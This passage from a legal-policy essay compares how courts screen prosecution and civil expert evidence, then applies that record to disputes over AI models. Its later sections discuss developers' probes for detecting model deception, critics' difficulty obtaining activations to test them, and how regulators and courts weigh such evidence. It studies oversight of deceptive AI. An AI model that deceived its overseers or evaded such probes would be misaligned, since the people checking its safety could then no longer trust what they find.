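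Combining all civil experts can also hide a difference between plaintiffs and defendants. Seaman reports that judges admitted 98 of 135 investigators in civil cases. Hypothetically, that total could be made up of 65 of 100 plaintiffs' investigators and 33 of 35 defendants' investigators, so her overall civil rate is compatible with quite severe treatment of plaintiffs.

In *Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed* (2016), the criminologist Dioso-Villa examined 57 federal and state opinions on fire and arson experts and classified them by who had offered the expert: a prosecutor, a criminal defendant, a civil plaintiff or a civil defendant. She hypothesized that judges would be harder on defendants' experts in criminal cases and on plaintiffs' experts in civil ones.

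In the opinions she studied, Dioso-Villa found that the party's role had an effect she describes as "profound". It remained after she controlled for the judge's political affiliation, the lawyers' experience, the expert's qualifications and the rules of evidence in force. These controls make her study more informative than a simple count, because better-qualified experts or more experienced lawyers might otherwise explain why one side wins more often. The difference was smaller on appeal but still visible, as one would expect given that appeals courts defer to trial judges.

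Dioso-Villa's sample is small for the number of comparisons she makes. Splitting 57 opinions by four kinds of party and two levels of court leaves about seven for each combination, before accounting for politics, experience or qualifications. With so few opinions, a handful of unusual cases can change the estimate considerably. Her result is good evidence that the kind of party mattered in these opinions, but not a precise measure of how much it matters in general.

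Beety and Oliva (2019), in *Evidence on Fire*, reach a similar conclusion in stronger terms. They contrast "lax admissibility" of unreliable fire evidence in criminal cases with "strict exclusion" of the same evidence in civil ones. They argue that the evidence deserves suspicion because police officers and other first responders without training in chemistry or physics largely developed the field, and because its investigators face no proficiency tests and need no more than a high-school education.

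In Seaman's count, federal judges admitted nearly three-quarters of civil fire experts outright, which is hard to reconcile with "strict exclusion." The difference may depend partly on which courts one examines. Beety and Oliva note that 31 states had not adopted *Kumho Tire*. In those states, a judge can classify fire investigation as technical rather than scientific, which leaves the defendant with no right to a Daubert challenge.

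This creates a problem for any study that mixes state and federal opinions. Seaman found very few federal criminal opinions on fire experts and a great many federal civil ones. If a mixed sample takes its criminal opinions mainly from states with weak screening and its civil opinions mainly from federal courts, prosecutors' experts will do better even if no judge favours prosecutors. Dioso-Villa's control for the rules of evidence should remove some of this distortion. Seaman avoided it by using only federal cases, but that left her few prosecutions to study.

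### Prosecution evidence that judges did exclude

In some fire cases, courts have also screened the government's experts carefully. In *United States v. Smallwood* (2010), a Kentucky woman accepted that someone had started a fire deliberately but denied that she had done it. She said she had fled up the stairs ahead of the flames. The judge let the government's expert testify that her burns did not fit her account of being on the stairwell, but not about how the fire would have spread through the house, because he had no experiments or studies to support that opinion. The judge reviewed the defence expert's opinions in the same way, admitting some and excluding others.

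Drunk-driving cases provide a larger body of such rulings. In a 2010 article, law professor Joseph Sanders compared how judges ruled on alcohol tests and on other forensic evidence. According to Seaman, Sanders found that judges will exclude prosecution evidence if they can tell good evidence from bad in the individual case.

An alcohol test is relatively easy to challenge in a particular case, because a defendant can argue that the officer skipped a step, and a judge can accept the argument without rejecting alcohol testing as a whole. Georgia allows similar challenges, even though its statute says that expert opinions in criminal cases "shall always be admissible". Its courts generally admit the roadside eye test, in which an officer looks for jerky eye movements, but a defendant may still dispute how the officer carried it out. Risinger's state-court figures also fit this account, since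 the eye test was one of the subjects on which prosecutors lost more often.

Judges have much less information for evaluating handwriting evidence. If an examiner says that the defendant wrote a note, there is usually no way to check that answer, so the defence has to attack the whole method. Excluding the examiner means rejecting a kind of evidence that courts have accepted for decades. Seaman suggests that fire investigation may be changing because researchers can burn a test room and see whether a supposed sign of arson also appears after an accidental fire. Researchers can also test handwriting examiners on samples whose writers are known to the researchers, as the test with the 8 percent error rate did, so Seaman goes too far in saying that nobody could show an examiner to be wrong. But as she notes, the profession has resisted such testing.

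Sanders's evidence weakens the claim that judges admit whatever prosecutors offer. It does not show that judges treat prosecutors and plaintiffs alike, because drunk-driving tests have no large civil counterpart. A judge might exclude a badly run breath test and still be more lenient with prosecutors than with plaintiffs in every other field.

The handwriting rulings are the strongest evidence against the idea that the civil-criminal gap comes only from the mix of expertise. Civil and criminal courts were judging the same field under the same rule, and the gap remains under every reasonable way of counting the rulings. The fire rulings are less clear because Seaman's comparison between courts shows no gap, Dioso-Villa's comparison between parties shows one, and both samples are too small to be conclusive.

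The quality of the individual experts remains unmeasured. Dioso-Villa's control for qualifications only partly addresses this, because a well-qualified investigator can still use a bad method. A better study would have specialists grade each expert's report without knowing who commissioned it, then check whether judges treated reports with the same grade alike. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a real difference in how judges treated at least one kind of expertise, but not an estimate of how much of Risinger's overall gap was unfair.

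## Why did one rule give two results?

Civil and criminal judges disagreed about handwriting examiners even though they applied the same rule. Legal scholars have suggested at least six possible reasons. Judges have stated some of these in their opinions, while others are guesses about what judges feel but do not write down.

### Past admission as proof

A judge deciding whether a forensic method is reliable can ask for experiments or look to earlier rulings. In *United States v. Crisp* (2003), a federal appeals court relied mainly on earlier rulings. It held that fingerprint identification had strong general acceptance, "not only in the expert community, but in the courts as well", and noted that American courts had admitted it since at least 1911. *The Admission of Forensic Science Evidence in Litigation*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report on forensic science, points out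 that the court cited no studies of the method's reliability. The court also repeated a claim from an earlier ruling that the error rate was "essentially zero". A year later, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the government eventually paid him $2 million.

Other courts reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Prime* (2005), an appeals court approved a handwriting examiner's testimony partly because the FBI, the CIA and postal inspectors used handwriting analysis. In *Hawkins v. State* (1996), Georgia's Court of Appeals held that the roadside eye test for drunkenness was already an accepted procedure.

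In *How Daubert and its Progeny Have Failed Criminalistics Evidence*, Kaye (2018) describes how judges fitted this reasoning to the five Daubert factors. On testing, one court wrote that fingerprint comparison "has been tested in the adversarial system for over a century". Several courts counted a routine check by a second examiner as peer review. Kaye objects that a second examiner can confirm that the first one followed the procedure, but not that the procedure gives the right answer.

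A trial is a poor test of a forensic method because nobody in the courtroom knows the right answer. In 2008 a firearms examiner told Judge Jed Rakoff that his error rate was zero because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". But the juries may have convicted because they believed him. *Up to the Courts*, which describes this testimony, contrasts such examiners with a car mechanic. If she replaces the fuel pump and the car still won't start, she knows at once that her diagnosis was wrong.

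Bite-mark evidence shows how far a single precedent can spread. In *People v. Marx*, a 1975 California case, the defendant had visibly irregular teeth and had left a deep bite on the victim's nose, which one expert called the clearest he had ever seen. The court accepted the identification. A year later, an Illinois court relied partly on *Marx* to accept a much less clear mark, although four forensic dentists had testified that such identifications were unreliable. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court admitted bite-mark evidence in a death penalty case after only a paragraph of discussion, noting that more than thirty states had done so. Risinger mentions one published test from 1975 in which experienced examiners got 76 percent of their identifications wrong.

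A judge may follow precedent even when she doubts the method behind the evidence. In *United States v. Green* (2005), Judge Gertner thought that testimony matching shell casings to a gun should not pass the Daubert test. She let the examiner describe similarities anyway, because every court since *Daubert* had admitted such testimony and she was confident that an appeals court would reject any other decision.

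Precedent is the best documented of the six causes, since the judges give it as their reason. But it can't explain the whole gap, because civil judges had the same precedents on handwriting and still excluded most of the examiners in Seaman's count. Bernstein (2009), in *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution*, adds that judges used to admit engineers routinely in lawsuits over defective products, but now treat them with great scepticism unless they have objective support. Judges were evidently willing to abandon old habits in civil cases.

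### Money and expertise on the defence side

A criminal defendant who wants to exclude an examiner's testimony needs a lawyer who understands the method's weaknesses, and usually a scientist who can explain them. Bernstein quotes a description of public defenders as "inexperienced, overworked, and underpaid". He also notes that most forensic scientists work in laboratories that the prosecution controls, and may not assist defendants. A company facing an injury claim can usually pay for both the lawyer and the scientist.

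Risinger found that defence lawyers had hardly tried to challenge the weakest forensic methods. He had expected to find many serious challenges that judges had rejected. Experts identified bite marks in 48 reported cases after *Daubert*, and the other side questioned the method's reliability in only four or five. Handwriting experts featured in about 180 state cases, with one recorded challenge to the method.

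Weak challenges lower the exclusion rate, but experts who go unchallenged don't affect it. Neufeld argues that defence challenges are usually perfunctory, with no witnesses or new data. A judge who hears nothing new will probably just cite earlier decisions, so the defence's lack of money also helps keep old precedents in place.

*People v. Castro*, a 1989 New York case, is an example of a well-funded challenge to DNA evidence. The judge heard ten expert witnesses over twelve weeks and excluded the laboratory's finding of a match. Drunk-driving defendants also brought unusually many challenges. Challenges to ways of measuring drunkenness made up 45 of the state challenges Risinger counted, more than one in five. He attributes this to middle-class drivers who want to keep their licences and can afford to fight. Almost all of these challenges failed, so although money made a challenge more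 likely, it didn't make success likely.

Risinger asks readers to imagine that a large liability for General Motors depended on bite-mark evidence. He is surely right that its lawyers would attack the method harder than a public defender can. But this is only a thought experiment, and there is some evidence that differences between lawyers don't fully explain the two results. In Dioso-Villa's study of fire experts, the kind of party still mattered after she controlled for the lawyers' experience. A shortage of money also can't explain why judges excluded most of the challenged experts that defendants did hire.

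### Deference on appeal

Appeals courts are supposed to defer to trial judges equally in civil and criminal cases, and *Joiner* forbids them to review decisions to exclude expert evidence more strictly than decisions to admit it. So deference alone should preserve trial judges' rulings without favouring either side.

In practice it may be less neutral. The National Academies observe that appeals courts seem more willing to second-guess trial judges on scientific evidence in civil cases than in criminal ones. Judge Gertner's prediction in *Green* also suggests she didn't expect much deference if she excluded the examiner, though she is only one judge.

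Harmless error has a clearer effect, since a defendant can win the argument about an expert and stay convicted. In the state DNA rulings that Risinger studied, defendants won thirteen times. Four of those wins led to a new trial. In another four the court found the error harmless, in four more it only sent the case back for a reliability hearing, and the remaining win concerned a ruling before trial. A defence lawyer with little money has less reason to pay for a challenge if the client may stay in prison even after winning it.

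These rules help explain why appeals did not close the gap, but not how it arose, since it also appears in trial judges' own opinions.

### The cost of freeing a guilty person

If a judge wrongly admits an examiner's testimony, an innocent person may go to prison, and it may take decades for anyone to find out. The effects of excluding the testimony may show much sooner, because the prosecution may collapse the same week and a guilty person may go free. A judge who pictures that outcome more vividly than a wrongful conviction will lean towards admitting the evidence.

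Judges seldom put this reason in writing. Among these cases, *Crisp* comes closest, with a remark that excluding fingerprint evidence until researchers had done more work would make "the best the enemy of the good". Letting examiners describe similarities is also consistent with this reason, since the prosecution keeps its witness. So is Risinger's suggestion that judges found it easier to take challenges to DNA seriously because the science was usually good enough to be admitted eventually.

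But high stakes can also push a judge the other way. In *Maryland v. Rose* (2007), a state trial judge barred testimony that a fingerprint matched the defendant's, saying that reliability was critically important because the defendant faced a possible death sentence. Civil judges also see immediate harm when an injured person loses a case for lack of an expert. The explanation therefore holds only if judges mind freeing a guilty defendant much more than leaving an injured plaintiff with nothing. Many probably do, but none of these studies measured it. The National Academies say there are no good studies even of how many convictions are lost because of faulty forensic evidence.

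### The campaign against "junk science"

Peter Huber's 1991 book *Galileo's Revenge* popularised the phrase "junk science". According to Risinger, the book dealt almost exclusively with unreliable experts who testified against civil defendants. Companies are the usual targets of such suits, so they had an obvious interest in the argument. Risinger doubts it was pure coincidence that the Supreme Court then settled the standard for experts in a civil case, *Daubert*, and completed it in two more civil cases.

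Prosecutors, by contrast, often sided with plaintiffs' lawyers against adopting Rule 702 in the states. Bernstein, who supports strict screening, calls prosecutors the leading opponents of adoption. He thinks they probably exaggerated how much the rule would hurt them, because defence lawyers so rarely use it.

The campaign was real, but its effect on particular rulings is harder to show. Denbeaux and Risinger found that disputes over reliability began to increase around 1985, so Huber's book can't have started the trend, though it may have strengthened it. Prosecutors' resistance in the states can't explain the gap in federal courts, where Rule 702 already applied, and prosecutors lost a larger share of challenges in state courts than in federal ones.

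The campaign may have influenced judges more indirectly. A judge who has read for years about dishonest experts in injury suits may distrust other civil experts, even those who compare signatures. This would fit the hostile tone Seaman found in civil handwriting opinions, but it is conjecture.

### Different kinds of experts

Slobogin (2003), in *The Structure of Expertise in Criminal Cases*, argues that the Daubert test hurts criminal defendants because it rewards verifiable knowledge. A prosecution chemist who says that a powder is cocaine can show that the method works on samples whose contents are known, but a defense psychiatrist who explains what a defendant believed at the time of a killing has no known answer to check against. Slobogin predicts that in the long run the test will make criminal trials less fair and less reliable.

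Verifiability does not explain the pattern of exclusions very well, although the argument is plausible and judges did exclude most challenged defence experts. Lie-detector examiners were the largest group of excluded experts. By Risinger's count, defendants offered polygraph evidence 53 times and lost all but four, and those 49 losses make up about 40 percent of all defence expert exclusions. Without the polygraph cases, the rejection rate falls from about 75 to about 66 percent.

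A polygraph is easier to test than a psychiatrist's account of someone's beliefs. Risinger thinks that under ideal conditions it is probably more dependable than some evidence that judges routinely admit. He still approves of excluding it, because otherwise lawyers could demand a polygraph test of every witness in every case.

Courts' treatment of police officers and psychologists is even harder to reconcile with Slobogin's account. Prosecutors often call officers to explain how drug rings operate or what criminal slang means. Defendants challenged such witnesses 22 times in Risinger's cases. Two challenges partly succeeded, but neither led to a reversal. When defendants called psychologists to explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes, courts rejected these experts in about two-thirds of roughly 30 cases.

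The psychologists drew on many controlled experiments, while the officers relied mostly on experience. If judges had cared mainly about verifiability, the psychologists should have done better. Some judges gave other reasons, such as a worry that the testimony would confuse the jury. In *A Non-Romantic View of Expert Testimony*, LaRue and Caudill (2004) quote two other researchers, Groscup and Penrod, who suspect that courts see police officers as "inherently reliable". That explanation fits the results better.

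Slobogin may well be right that a demand for verifiability would hurt defendants if judges applied it consistently, but in these cases judges applied it mainly to one side. His argument also compares the two sides of a criminal trial, so it does not explain why plaintiffs' experts fared worse than prosecutors'.

### Where the defence won

Prosecutors lost a fair number of rulings in three fields, and those rulings are a useful test of the six causes. The table gives Risinger's counts, with handwriting for comparison. Nearly all the rulings come from state courts.

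| Evidence | Rulings | Defence wins | Main reasons for the wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 93 | 13 | How to calculate or express the rarity of a match |
| Roadside eye test | 24 | 16 | No reliability hearing (11); officer's qualifications not shown (3) |
| Psychological syndromes | 27 | 12 | Expert vouched that abuse had happened or that the victim was truthful |
| Handwriting | 1 | 0 | – |

In one syndrome case, the court decided two appeals differently. That case counts for both sides, so the government won 16. The three fields account for about 41 of the 50 rulings against prosecutors in state courts. In all other fields combined, prosecutors lost about nine of 68 challenges, or 13 percent, which is close to the 9 percent in federal appeals. These sums are approximate, and leaving out the fields where prosecutors lost most often necessarily improves their record in the rest. Still, the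 figures suggest that state judges were no tougher in general than federal judges, but heard more cases in these three fields.

DNA evidence was easier for defence lawyers to challenge than handwriting evidence. University scientists had developed the method for purposes unrelated to crime and were already debating its limits in journals, so independent experts were easy to find. Defence lawyers also had money to hire them, because DNA featured in serious, widely reported cases. And because the method was new, judges could not cite decades of past admissions. The results fit the explanations based on precedent and money very well.

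The eye test had less scientific backing, but an appeals court could rule for the driver without rejecting the test itself. It could order a hearing or find that nobody had shown the officer was trained. Only one ruling, from Kansas, arguably rejected the test in general. Over a thousand other state opinions since *Daubert* mention the test, and most accept it with little or no question.

Syndrome evidence is more complicated. Prosecutors often used it to show that a child had been sexually abused, but the research did not identify symptoms that distinguished abuse from other traumas. Courts had also begun to recognise that suggestive questioning can give children false memories. Six of the twelve defence wins concerned a diagnosis offered as proof that the abuse had happened or that the child was truthful. Even so, courts accepted similar evidence in five or six of the government's wins,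 and Risinger found no case where a court objected to an expert who only described how victims generally behave.

In each of these fields, someone outside the police had questioned the evidence, and a judge could usually rule for the defendant on a narrow point. Neither was true of handwriting until Risinger, Denbeaux and Saks collected the published tests, and Denbeaux and Saks began to testify about them. Defendants then brought nine reported challenges in federal courts, and judges restricted the examiner's testimony in two of them. Nobody collected tests and testified in the same way about bite marks, and judges went on admitting them almost automatically. Yet bite marks were the newer technique. Courts had accepted them mainly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and handwriting in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This comparison suggests that organised criticism matters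 more than the age of a technique. However, Risinger was one of the critics, and two restrictions are limited evidence.

### Rival readings of the gap

Even a complete list of causes would not settle whether the gap is unfair. Judges seem more likely to trust the police and the government in particular than to favour the more powerful party in general. The contrast between police officers and eyewitness psychologists supports the idea that judges favour power, but the treatment of companies does not. In the few relevant challenges that Risinger sampled, civil defendants' experts did only slightly better than plaintiffs' experts in federal appeals, and no better in state courts. If judges simply favoured power, companies should have done nearly as well as prosecutors.

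Prosecutors may also win more often because they offer better evidence. Risinger partly agrees, since he considers most of the rulings on DNA and polygraphs correct. But DNA does not account for prosecutors' success. Excluding DNA challenges, prosecutors lost 37 of 118 challenges in state courts, or 31 percent, compared with 40 percent for civil plaintiffs, a fairly small difference that better evidence could explain. In federal courts, only 14 of 80 challenges concerned DNA, and prosecutors still lost only about one in ten of the others. If better evidence explains that result, it would have to come from fields such as fingerprints and firearms, where the National Academies found little research to support examiners' claims.

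Another possibility is that civil courts are too strict, not that criminal courts are too lax. LaRue and Caudill attribute a version of this view to Neil Cohen, who argued that the law "should allow in conclusions that science filters out". A scientist can wait for stronger evidence before concluding that a drug causes birth defects, but a court has to decide the case now, and the plaintiff needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Margaret Berger, whom they also quote, complained that *Daubert* makes judges focus on how an expert's data came about rather than on what the evidence proves. She was writing about criminal trials, but the same focus could hurt a plaintiff whose expert combines several imperfect studies.

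Bernstein takes the opposite view of the civil cases. He calls the Bendectin and breast-implant suits "legal atrocities" that could not have arisen under the present rule. He also credits strict screening with helping to expose massive fraud in claims over silicosis, a lung disease. He complains that some federal judges still admit experts in civil cases under older, looser precedents.

Exclusion rates can't settle this disagreement, because a gap between two rates does not show which of them is wrong. Judges could be too strict with plaintiffs and too lenient with prosecutors at the same time. Risinger suggests as much when he warns that a single standard will either admit too much doubtful prosecution evidence or exclude too much adequate evidence in injury cases. The National Academies' review of forensic methods independently supports the claim that judges are too lenient with prosecutors.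 To support the claim that they are too strict with plaintiffs, someone would have to check whether later research proved the excluded experts right.

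## Who in a dispute over an AI model resembles the prosecutor, the defendant or the plaintiff?

The court record can guide expectations about AI only if the parties to a dispute over a model resemble the parties to a trial. They do, but loosely, and the same company can resemble different trial parties depending on what it claims and whom it has to persuade.

### Matching the parties

The developer whose probe found no sign of deception in 10,000 test conversations is in much the same position as a prosecutor with a crime laboratory if it cites that result to win approval for a release. Its own staff built the test, ran it and judged how well it works, and the company decides what outsiders may see. A critic who disputes the result is like a defendant's expert, looking for faults in someone else's test with less money and only the material the developer hands over.

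The positions change once someone says a model harmed them. Suppose a man loses his savings by following a chatbot's advice and sues the developer, arguing that the model misled him. As a civil plaintiff, he has to prove his claim and probably needs an expert to do it. The developer is now a civil defendant and can win without proving that its model is safe.

The federal trial judges in Risinger's count were much harder on experts called by civil plaintiffs and criminal defendants than on prosecutors' experts. They also favored civil defendants' experts, but less strongly. If the people who judge AI evidence behaved like these judges, the developer would have an advantage in each of these positions. This prediction is weakest for a developer being sued, because Risinger's evidence about civil defendants' experts was thin and mixed.

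Whether the advantage would carry over also depends on what caused it. A developer usually has more money than its critics and employs many of the people who understand its models, much as prosecutors control most forensic laboratories. Regulators could also accept a developer's test because they have accepted that kind of test before. But judges seem to have trusted the police and the government in particular, and a developer is a private company that earns money by releasing its model. Companies' experts did much worse than prosecutors' experts in court. A regulator might therefore be as suspicious of a developer's probe as of a drug company's study of its own drug.

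### Where the analogy fails

Those comparisons cover only half of the possible cases. The table sorts evidence about a model by who offers it and what they want to show.

| Who offers the evidence | To show that the model is safe | To show that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Like a prosecutor when seeking approval; like a civil defendant when answering a claim of harm | No close match in court |
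| An outsider | No close match in court | Like a civil plaintiff when claiming harm; like an accused person's expert when disputing a safety claim |

Developers sometimes publish risk claims about their own models. Prosecutors, by contrast, don't call experts to argue for an acquittal, though they must hand over evidence that helps the accused. A decision-maker may find a developer's warning unusually credible because it could delay the company's product. But the warning may also benefit the company by advertising the model's capabilities or by building support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

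Outsiders sometimes argue that a developer or another critic has overstated a risk. They might be academics with no stake in the dispute, or businesses that want access to a less restricted model.

These two unmatched cases separate biases that the court figures mix together. A prosecutor's expert nearly always supports guilt, so a judge who trusts prosecutors and a judge who readily believes evidence of guilt will make the same rulings. With AI, a decision-maker might favour developers whatever they claim, or favour claims that a model is safe whoever makes them. If the bias is towards developers, a developer's warning would pass more easily than an outsider's based on the same kind of probe. If it is towards claims of safety, both warnings would face the same resistance.

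AI disputes outside court also have no jury, so a regulator or company committee usually both screens the evidence and decides what to believe. It can read a critic's report, give it no weight and approve the model without ruling separately on the report's reliability. A count of excluded evidence would miss this, even if it happened to every critic.

No single burden of proof applies to all disputes over AI models. Suppose a committee studies a probe and cannot tell whether it works. The release waits if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but goes ahead if critics have to show that it is dangerous. The committee may have judged the evidence fairly in both cases, so a run of decisions in the developer's favour would not by itself demonstrate bias.

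The law does assign the burden of proof for some narrower questions. Under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model crosses a set threshold of training computation can argue that the model poses no "systemic risk", but must substantiate that argument.

### A documented case: DNA-matching software

The closest documented parallel is a dispute over TrueAllele, a program that, like STRmix, calculates likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures. Prosecutors rely on its results, but its source code is a trade secret. Defendants have asked for the code so that their own experts can look for errors.

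Courts have held admissibility hearings on TrueAllele in more than fifty criminal proceedings. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identified 24 of these in which the parties fought over the source code. Courts refused to order its disclosure in 21 of the 24.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a 2015 California case, the court thought the defendant did not need the code for TrueAllele. Patents and published articles described the method, and the defence had shown in its declaration that it understood how the program worked. The court also pointed to expert testimony and peer-reviewed validation studies, which test whether a program gives correct answers. Most of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who had developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

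A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before it, and that the seventh acknowledged his professional involvement. Those studies could not justify keeping the code from the defence, because the defence wanted the code to check claims like those in the studies.

The defence in *Pickett* also had an argument that most defendants lack. Experts had already examined the source code of FST, another DNA program that used the same general method. They found that FST left out places in the DNA that carried little information. Nobody could have discovered this from the program's documentation, and the omission later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The experts could examine FST only because a federal judge had ordered its code disclosed in an earlier case.

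Both courts applied versions of the *Frye* test rather than *Daubert*. Cen and colleagues found that *Daubert* made little difference for defendants, even though testing and error rates are among its explicit factors. In *State v. Simmer*, Nebraska's highest court applied *Daubert* and still declined to require independent testing of the code. The three courts that did order disclosure applied three different standards. All three rulings were fairly recent, and in each case the defence could point to errors that outsiders had found in comparable software. Three rulings are too few to compare the standards precisely, but they fit the wider evidence that a test's wording matters less than how judges apply it.

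A court can have a good reason to refuse access to a program's code. Laboratories can measure the program's errors without the code by running it on thousands of DNA mixtures whose contributors they know. But the program's owner may have designed the tests, and the tests may not cover the kind of mixture in dispute. Cen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models can perform much worse on data unlike their test data. For the same reason, a probe that detects a model's lies about geography may miss its lies about money.

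The TrueAllele rulings are also limited evidence for an AI bias, because they concern access to code, whereas Risinger counted rulings on whether experts could testify. There is also no matching set of civil TrueAllele cases, so the 21 refusals cannot show that judges would have treated a civil litigant better. They are good evidence that a developer's own studies can persuade a court that outsiders do not need access to the code.

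AI critics may face a harder version of the problem, because a model developer can control both the probe and the model being examined. Perlin's company controlled its program but not the DNA the program analysed, which came from a crime scene.

### Why access requires proof and proof requires access

A critic who asks for access usually has to give a reason. Suppose she suspects that a developer's probe misses many lies, and asks for the model's activations. The developer replies that its own tests found few misses, and that she has no evidence against them. To get that evidence, she would have to run the probe on new lies, which requires the activations she asked for, not just the model's answers.

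Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", in which a private party can demand that others justify a request while withholding what they would need to justify it. They list seven things that the two sides hold unequally: the model, data, documentation, records of how people use the model, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A critic who wins access to the activations may still be unable to pay for the computers to analyse them.

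A court may also decide that a challenger doesn't need access to a model's internals. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to a sentencing report that included a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program. He could not find out how it had calculated the score. Wisconsin's highest court held that he could challenge it adequately by checking the program's inputs and the resulting score, and that earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. It required future reports to carry a written warning about the program's limits, but a warning doesn't let anyone test whether the score was wrong. Interpretability research is based on the idea that inputs and outputs can leave out something important, so the reasoning in *Loomis* would be particularly damaging to a critic who relies on such research.

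### When an AI company is the defendant

In the TrueAllele cases, the developer was neither the prosecutor nor the accused, and courts give outsiders to a case extra protection against demands for their secrets. A plaintiff who sues an AI company directly should therefore find it easier to obtain the company's secrets, especially since civil parties can demand relevant material from each other before trial.

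In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man accuses the software company Workday of discrimination, saying that automated screening rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. His lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to check its tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to a fact sheet in which the company said it had tested the tool statistically for bias, but Cen and colleagues report that the court accepted Workday's answer without further inquiry. The plaintiffs also want to know how other applicants fared. Workday says those records belong to the employers that use its software, and the employers have referred the plaintiffs back to Workday.

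*Kadrey v. Meta* fits the worry about developers' own studies more closely. Authors who accused Meta of copying their books to train its models asked for the raw data behind one stage of training. The judge refused the request as too burdensome, relying on Meta's own technical paper, which described the raw data as "massive". Meta had written that passage to explain why it preferred a smaller set of better examples, not to estimate the burden of handing over the rest. The court did order Meta to produce another set of training data.

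Other companies have lost such arguments. UnitedHealth, an insurer, asked a court to limit the first stage of a lawsuit to whether its prediction tool had replaced doctors' decisions about the named patients. That would have postponed examining how the tool affected everyone else, and the judge refused. In the *New York Times* case against Microsoft and OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep records of its models' answers that it would otherwise have deleted, although the company objected that this would harm users' privacy.

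Cen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate recurring arguments about access, not to measure how often each side wins, so their civil cases cannot provide percentages to compare with Risinger's. The disputes are also more about documents and data than about the inner workings of a model.

### What federal courts may do about machine-generated evidence

An expert who relies on an AI system in federal court already has to satisfy Rule 702. The harder case is when a party offers the system's output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

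Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the first draft, according to its agenda book (2026). In his May *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explained that many people thought the phrase "machine-generated" covered too much, and that they disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

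The committee rewrote the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A party offering such a system's output would have to notify the other side and, ordinarily, provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof of reliability only in exceptional circumstances.

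A probe that predicts whether an answer is deceptive would probably fall under that definition. If so, a plaintiff would normally need an expert to show a jury the probe's forty flags, even if running the probe took only an afternoon. The developer could ask one of its own engineers to explain why the probe found nothing. Proskauer reports that commentators raised a similar objection, fearing that the cost of experts would disadvantage poorer litigants.

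The rule's opponents included people who regularly have to prove things in court. The Justice Department, which employs federal prosecutors, cast the only vote against publishing the first draft. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a later 13-page letter in which the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and said existing rules were enough. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that the draft could endanger routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. On the other side, Furman's report cites the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which warned that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

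The disagreement continued after the redraft. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether it needs the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Speakers there struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the published draft, but the committee was still studying its replacement. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), and for now judges have only the existing rules.

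### Who else decides, and how openly

Most decisions about releasing a model never reach a court. The table compares the main decision-makers on three points that affect how easily a critic can be heard and how easily anyone can check their decisions for bias.

| Decision-maker | Who can submit evidence | Who pays for it | Are the reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court | The parties and their experts | Each party | Often, in written opinions |
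| European Commission | The developer; a scientific panel; companies that build on the model | The developer for its own tests; the Commission for evaluations it orders | The developer receives them; the public may see only part |
| California authorities under SB 53 | The developer; members of the public reporting serious incidents; employees who report dangers | Mostly the developer | The developer publishes its own assessment; the state publishes summaries |
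| Hired auditor | Mainly the developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the law and the contract |
| Developer's board | Whoever the company chooses to hear; some employees | The developer | Only as far as the company chooses |

The European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its power to fine their developers took effect in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission could therefore avoid the circular problem that defeats private critics, because it doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before looking inside it.

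Critics have little control over whether the Commission examines a general-purpose model, however. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and a company that builds on someone else's model can file a complaint. The Act gives researchers and campaigners no equivalent right. Before the Commission acts against a developer, it has to explain its reasons and let the developer respond. The Act also protects trade secrets, so a critic might learn the result without seeing why the Commission accepted one probe and rejected another.

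California relies more on disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the attorney general can seek penalties. A critic whose probe suggests a danger that has not yet caused an incident has no obvious place to send the result.

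Illinois' SB 315 gives outside auditors a role. An auditor can examine material that a developer would never publish, but one chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to avoid offending a client, as a private laboratory might with a police force that sends it most of its work. The auditor also sees mainly what the developer provides. Unless someone passes on critics' tests, the auditor may approve a probe without learning that outsiders found it unreliable.

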